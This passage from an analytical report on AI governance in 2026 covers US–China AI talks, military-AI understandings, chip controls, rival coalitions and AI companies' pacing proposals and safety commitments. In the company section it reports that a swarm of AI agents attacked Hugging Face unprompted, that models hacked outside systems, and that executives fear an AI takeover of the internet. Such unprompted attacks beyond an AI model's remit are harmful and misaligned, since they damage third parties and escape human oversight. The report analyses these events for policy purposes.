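| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | To discuss AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for incidents | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | To keep humans involved in military decisions | None |
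| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026, led by the United States | To cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | None; the declaration is non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 signatories, led by China | To found an organisation for AI cooperation | None announced |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel, 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | To meet and to hear scientific findings | None |
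| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | To allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | None; no deadlines or common risk limits |

### A dialogue and a hotline

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments announced new channels for consultation. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in US–China technology relations discussed the "uncertain promise" of these channels. They had reason to be cautious, because American and Chinese officials had held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round followed.

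This time the talks continued. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, just before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who also handles trade with China, led the American side. Keohane thought this kind of overlap between issues made bargains easier.

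The presidents then agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the American text, the dialogue is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, it is an "AI Dialogue" and the next exchange is "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the AI agreement seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

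The obligations are very light. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

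Both countries could still gain from the channel, although probably only in some kinds of emergency. Suppose a laboratory loses control of a model, which spreads into the other country's networks. To use invented numbers, reporting the accident would do the laboratory's government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the other government mistakes the intrusion for an attack and retaliates, doing 50 units of harm. Silence would then do 5 units of harm on average, so the government would do better to report the accident. If the laboratory had caught the model before it got out, there would be almost no risk of a misunderstanding, and the government would do better to stay silent. The channel would therefore mostly carry news of accidents that the other side might notice anyway. It would do much less to reveal near misses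 inside laboratories, which a rival would need to know about to judge how dangerous the newest models are.

China's President Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while US President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is roughly what the race models predict, since the country that is behind gains more from a slowdown. But Xi risked little by calling for safeguards if he expected Trump to refuse them, so his appeal is weak evidence that China would accept inspections or a ceiling on training.

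It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. It was still due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, so one or both governments may count that meeting as the exchange. Neither the account of the meeting that Bessent gave the next day nor the published version of Xi's remarks mentions a separate session on AI.

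### Human control of military AI

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed, at their meeting in Shenzhen the day before, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement in both broad and narrow terms in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile. The last would cover only the decision to start a large operation, which neither president is likely to want to leave to AI.

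How much the United States has conceded depends on which military decisions it has promised to involve humans in. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Trump ordered an update to that directive in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. A promise covering only major operations would probably change nothing, but one covering every military decision would go well beyond the long-standing policy and so count as deep cooperation by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

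Chinese statements do not settle which version is right. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), posted by China's embassy in Sierra Leone, Xi said that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control", but did not mention weapons or armed forces. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. Bessent is therefore the main source for the military promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the promise would work.

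Verification would be extremely hard. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a weapon's software waits for human approval, and an army could change that software overnight. The narrow version may not need verification, though. A president who fears that a machine could start a nuclear war has reason to keep humans in charge of major operations whatever the other side does. The promise would then be self-enforcing, but mostly because it requires so little. The broad version would tempt states to cheat, since weapons that don't wait for a human can react faster.

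### The argument over chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence.

Access to better chips is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for restraint, but it has withheld that access to protect its lead. Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that relies on its lead for safety will want a lot in return for giving any of it up.

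The United States could still offer to relax the restrictions in later negotiations, because a president can do that much more quickly than the Senate can approve a treaty. American officials in 1955 thought similarly about their economic advantage in the arms race, and preferred to wait for better terms. But the offer may lose its value in the meantime. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own supply, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, Washington has time to wait, but if China catches up sooner, it will need American chips less and have a better alternative to an agreement.

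In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that easy deals could build trust. Trump and Xi's trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A larger bargain there could in principle include AI and chips, but Bessent has presented the military understanding as separate from the competition over AI.

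### Two rival clubs

The United States and China also recruited other countries while they talked to each other. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China had restricted its rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. The United States therefore had an obvious reason to look for other suppliers.

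Ten new partners signed the declaration at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The new partners included the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama. Some make equipment or have minerals, and Panama has the Panama Canal. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

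The signatories get a closer relationship with the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and may also get some money. The State Department planned three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. American companies expected to spend more than 2,000 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The grants would pay for a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama.

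The United States gains more than it gives up. It gets friendlier suppliers and better information about where goods are going, without accepting any limit on its own AI. The tracking system might eventually help with verification too, because inspectors could compare a country's declared data centres with records of chip shipments. But nobody has designed it for that purpose, and China would be unlikely to trust a register run by the United States and its partners.

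Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, mainly from the Global South, but that figure probably excludes China.

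Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to work together on innovation. China's planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Poorer members can hope for training, equipment and models they could not easily build, while China can hope for customers, technical standards that suit its companies, and support at the United Nations. As with Pax Silica, neither the organisation nor the plan would restrict the leading member's own models.

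According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States was interested in AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China had signed up so many partners. The timing roughly fits, since news of the planned dialogue came four days after the signing in Shanghai. But the two governments had already announced channels for consultation in May. The quality of Chinese models also seems a likelier reason for American concern, since cooperation with 28 mostly poorer countries gives China few of the chips it lacks.

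Competition between the clubs may help countries whose support neither power can assume, because they can ask both for better terms. But it does little to bring about an agreement to limit frontier AI, which would need the consent of both powers. Neither club includes both, and each lets its leader look cooperative without dealing with the other.

### Forums open to everyone

All 193 members of the United Nations could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, but it had no power to bind them. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth. Participants in a later discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues were broadly positive about the dialogue. Several saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract.

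Of the groups that sent in more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations, governments were the only one to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. An agreement meant to win over most governments would therefore need to offer them better access to AI. The United States and China would have to provide much of that access, and so far they seem to prefer to provide it through their own clubs.

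The UN's scientific panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate. Its leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. That makes the panel easier for powerful states to tolerate, and it might still reduce disagreement about the danger. Such disagreement seems to be a major obstacle, based on the race models. But the panel depends largely on information that companies decide to release.

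On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had five weeks left in his term. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the framework would need either very fast negotiations or a new mandate.

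On 9 November, a smaller group led by France signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the United States and China had not signed. Signing would have required very little of either, because the text lets a government decide that outside testing is not "appropriate" and sets no deadline for compliance. The Call gave France a way to lead on AI safety without having the most capable models.

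### Cheap, reversible or under their own control

The agreements that the two powers have joined mostly require little of them, are easy to leave, or are under their control. The dialogue takes some of their officials' time, and either president could abandon it without asking a legislature. Pax Silica and the new organisation in Shanghai are largely under their leaders' control.

The Paris Call suggests that states may decline to join an agreement even when it asks little of them. Otherwise, the United States and China could both have signed it. The American government may have disliked the precedent of outside testing, or preferred arrangements that it leads or can negotiate directly with China. Control seems to matter more to the United States than to China, which signed the Paris statement of 2025 although another country had written it. China has less to lose from international rules,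 and more to gain from being seen to support them while the United States stays away.

The record shows which offers governments accepted, but it doesn't show how the two powers would respond to a demanding agreement with good verification and a generous side payment, because nobody has publicly offered them one. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails comes closest to a refusal, but he was offered nothing in return. Fearon's argument about selection suggests that the two governments may have settled for a dialogue because they saw no way to enforce anything stronger.

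The Shenzhen understanding is the best counterexample to the pattern. Moving first might bring the largest advantage in military AI, yet Trump accepted a restriction on it only two months after resisting new guardrails. If the presidents meant the broad version, both countries have promised to give up some speed in war, and the pattern is wrong in an important case. They more likely meant the narrow version, given how Bessent went on to describe the understanding and how little either government has explained it. Even the narrow version goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

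That progression is the best argument for taking weak first steps seriously. In May 2026 the two governments had only announced some channels. By September they had agreed on a dialogue and a way to report incidents, and their armed forces had promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. By late November they had at least an oral understanding about military AI. Fudan University (2026) described the May summit as moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. The ozone agreements also began weakly, with a promise to study the problem, and required cuts two years later.

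But governments have often failed to build on their first steps on AI. The Geneva talks of 2024 lapsed, and the United States signed the Bletchley declaration but refused to sign the Paris statement 15 months later. G7 leaders did not mention the group's reporting framework for AI developers in their June 2026 summit texts, although officials had updated it the month before. The ozone precedent is encouraging mainly where new evidence makes the danger clearer and the leading country expects to gain from acting. The current talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

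As a modest next step, the two governments could define a serious incident, name the officials who would take calls about one, and send each other a test message. They could then compare how each tests the same freely available model, which would reveal something about their methods without exposing the weights of any proprietary model. They are unlikely to agree on inspections if they can't do this while relations are warm. Even if they can, each will still have to decide whether to accept limits it would rather not keep.

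## What AI companies have accepted, proposed and resisted

By the time Trump resisted new guardrails in September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies were asking for a slower pace of development, mostly one that their rivals would also have to follow.

### Calls to slow down together

Employees of AI companies published the first of these calls, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to slow automated AI research, in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research and advance faster than humans can control it, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone.

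The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and ordinary staff. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists ten of their employers, none of them Chinese. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result, so staff of those two companies were hardly defying their employers by signing.

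Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

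1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs the rest of the industry and, for some measures, government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

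Anthropic therefore promised to let evaluators monitor it, but did not promise to slow down if its rivals refused. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reported that the evaluators had started work. It also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if the company ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the September essay almost immediately (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon did too. Supporting a joint slowdown requires little of a company until someone organises one. OpenAI had already gone further by pausing parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So a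 leading company can temporarily stop some work on its own, at least when its own system has just caused an embarrassing accident.

### A ceiling or a speed limit?

In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities would depend on an agreement among the leading companies. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards worked before it crossed each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing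 to make", as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

An agreed limit needs an agreed measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

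(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure takes little computation and changes smoothly as models improve, so it is more convenient than an exam that every new model soon passes.

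Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model far better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit as its models became more dangerous. This is a serious objection, similar to the problem with a treaty that counts only training operations. Still, the two rivals slightly reduced information asymmetry by publishing comparable figures about their models, and they did so without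 a treaty.

The two companies' proposals also suit their competitive positions. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some agreed scale and its rival's scores 90. A ceiling of 100 would let the rival catch up while the leader waits, whereas a speed limit of 10 points a year would preserve the gap. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress, which he said would not sacrifice commercial advantage, while OpenAI proposed ceilings. The proposals differ in degree, because OpenAI's ceilings would rise over time, and both companies may well believe what they say about the danger. But negotiators should expect each company to favour the type of limit that least harms its position.

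### What companies have signed

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is probably the most demanding text that most of the leading companies have signed. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, whose developers must assess severe risks, report serious incidents and usually bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

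Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sell in Europe must obey the EU's AI Act, which the code helps them follow. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, since its officials would mainly check whether they kept to the code. Companies that refused would have to show compliance in some other way, and could expect more questions. From August 2026, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be nearly $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion. Because companies were choosing how to comply with a law they already faced, the code is weak evidence of what they would accept freely, but fairly good evidence that a large market can get American companies to accept safety rules their own government has not imposed.

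Purely voluntary promises have a patchier record. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to allow outside testing of their models and protect the models' weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the companies based on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

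These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would get a zero, even though it might have good reasons for staying silent. The distinction matters less to a partner in an agreement, because a promise does little to reassure a rival that can't see whether it is being kept.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they set. By 2025, METR had found published safety policies from 12 companies. The Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, made the Seoul promises, although the Chinese government did not join the states' declaration there. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek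 and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. Chinese firms are evidently willing to make such promises, although outsiders have even less information about whether they keep them.

The newest American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. None of these layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding",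 but it creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he planned to name someone to oversee the accord.

Six weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not, The Next Web reported. Google and Meta had just accepted outside auditors in Washington, so the Call's looser clause on testing is unlikely to be why they didn't sign. They may have objected to who was asking, or seen no benefit in signing a text that their own government had declined.

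### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies explicitly make their commitments depend on what other companies do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change.

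In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. The February 2026 version replaced this promise with a list of things Anthropic would do regardless of what others did and a list of things it thought the whole industry should do. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

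Both clauses exist because one careful company's restraint may do little to protect the public once a careless rival has released a dangerous model. But suppose two companies have such clauses and each is willing to keep strict safeguards as long as the other does. Strict safeguards are then stable, but so are weak ones. A single careless release by a third company could lead both to weaken their safeguards, and nothing in the clauses would lead them to strengthen them again. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change helps, because rivals that might otherwise suspect it of secretly relaxing its safeguards can see that it has not.

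Anthropic's clause resembles a strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leading firm pauses at some point while its rival races to catch up. Once the two are level, they can hold back together. Under Anthropic's clause, though, the promise to delay would lapse once the rival caught up, because Anthropic would no longer be ahead.

### Why would a company want limits?

Some executives are probably afraid of what they are building. A disaster would also harm their own families and companies, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model even purely selfish firms slow down for this reason if the risk is high. The best evidence for this motive is sacrifices by companies, such as OpenAI's partial pause or Anthropic's decision to let evaluators watch its training. There is also evidence against it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that on the day of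 the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, with a prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

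The desire for predictable rules is a more ordinary motive. A developer that faces different laws in California, New York and Brussels would rather have one standard. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for a federal law in June 2026. Such a law could also preempt, or replace, stricter state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts preemption only for the specific safety matters that a federal law covers. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas.

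Companies might also hope that following an agreed standard would protect them in court. If an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, a developer that had passed every required audit could argue that it had been careful. Amodei has rejected the strongest form of this protection, writing that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would be unlikely to volunteer this position, although audits might still help it with a jury.

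Voluntary promises may also keep governments from imposing rules that companies would like less. The accord was the US government's response to a series of alarming safety failures, and Trump's adviser David Sacks said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start". A light accord signed by the president was a very good result for a company that wanted no new laws.

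### The charge of protectionism

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would hurt their competitors more. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who have both warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Doctorow is a longstanding critic of big technology companies, whereas Horowitz's firm invests in start-ups that would have to follow the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge against Amodei personally. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race help police it.

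The economics behind the charge are sound. If audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The larger company might gain more than $20 million from the absence of new competitors. Developers that give their models away have a further worry, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending open models that summer, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on them.

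Lawmakers can remove much of this problem by exempting small developers. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies its strictest requirements only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using computing power above a very high threshold. Very few start-ups are close to meeting those criteria. A limit on AI capability would also constrain the leading company first, while its competitors could keep improving their models until they reached the limit.

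The reply is weaker for speed limits and for licences that only established companies could get. It also doesn't cover a serious challenger that is rich enough to exceed the exemption but still behind the leaders. A critic could reasonably ask a company that supports pacing to accept terms that might end its lead, such as a ceiling that lets others catch up. But a rule can be good even if its supporters are self-interested. DuPont wanted its European competitors to face limits on CFCs too, and the limits still helped the ozone layer.

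### Lobbying and antitrust

The companies have spent heavily on opposing sides of the politics of AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Brockman and Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman later signed both the White House accord and OpenAI's proposal for capability limits. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own political funds.

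Total spending on AI lobbying is hard to establish. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 billion for 2026. That would be more than a quarter of what all industries reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024, so the estimate probably includes the entire lobbying budgets of companies that also lobby on many other subjects.

Brockman's two roles don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can oppose 50 different state laws and still want a single agreement on superintelligence. But if the fund's candidates win and Congress then overrides state laws without replacing them with much, companies will face less pressure to accept any limit.

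Companies also point to antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers could sue for three times their losses. A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and named antitrust law as a main obstacle. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined the problem after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause.

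They described four versions of their scheme, which carry different legal risks:

| How the pause comes about | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, if they do not coordinate in private |
| Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions | High |
| Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails | High, though an independent test makes the safety purpose clearer |
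| The law requires a pause | Low, because the companies are obeying the government |

The risk ratings are a rough application of general American principles, and a court might see things differently.

Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to the second and third versions, but it does not stop a company from slowing down alone, admitting evaluators, publishing test results or asking Congress for a law. The federal government could also remove much of the obstacle. Congress could pass a narrow exemption, and the Defense Production Act already lets officials approve some voluntary agreements among companies and protects the participants from antitrust claims. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called on AI companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. State lawmakers cannot waive federal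 antitrust law, so the companies had a fair reason to hesitate, but that reason would no longer justify inaction if the federal government offered an exemption.

### When the government insists

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act quickly against an AI company. Early that month, an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis of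 October 2026, concludes that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the world, lost the use of its best products for 19 days without a new law or a vote in Congress. A president who wanted to hold American companies to an international limit would therefore have strong tools from the first day. But the tools are less reassuring to a foreign partner, because a later president could drop the controls as quickly as this one imposed them. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information, so another government could not have checked how it worked.

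The withdrawal of a product is also easier to enforce than a halt to research. Customers notice at once when a model disappears, but officials would need people inside the company, or good records from its data centres, to know whether the company had stopped training the next one. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help, but China would be unlikely to trust an American organisation's word, and Anthropic would surely object to giving Chinese inspectors the access it gives METR.

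### What companies would want from a treaty

American companies could make a treaty much harder to approve, though they could not veto one their government was determined to have. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. Companies that had asked for limits would find it awkward to lead a campaign against the treaty, and some might lobby for it, especially if they expected strict rules at home anyway. Investors and smaller developers would be freer to oppose it.

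So far AI companies have accepted audits, reports and visitors, none of which takes away their main source of income. Vaccine makers behaved similarly when they accepted Gavi's price cap in countries where they earned little. Before accepting a limit on training, AI companies would want it to bind every serious competitor, including Chinese ones, and to come with protection from antitrust suits.

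Anthropic, at least, would also want to keep China short of chips. Amodei proposes talking to Beijing about safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills that would tighten those controls. In a paper on the contest between the US and China up to 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. But an American president might have to offer China better chips to get a deal that bound Chinese developers. Amodei, the executive who has argued hardest for pacing, wants to withhold that concession more than any other.
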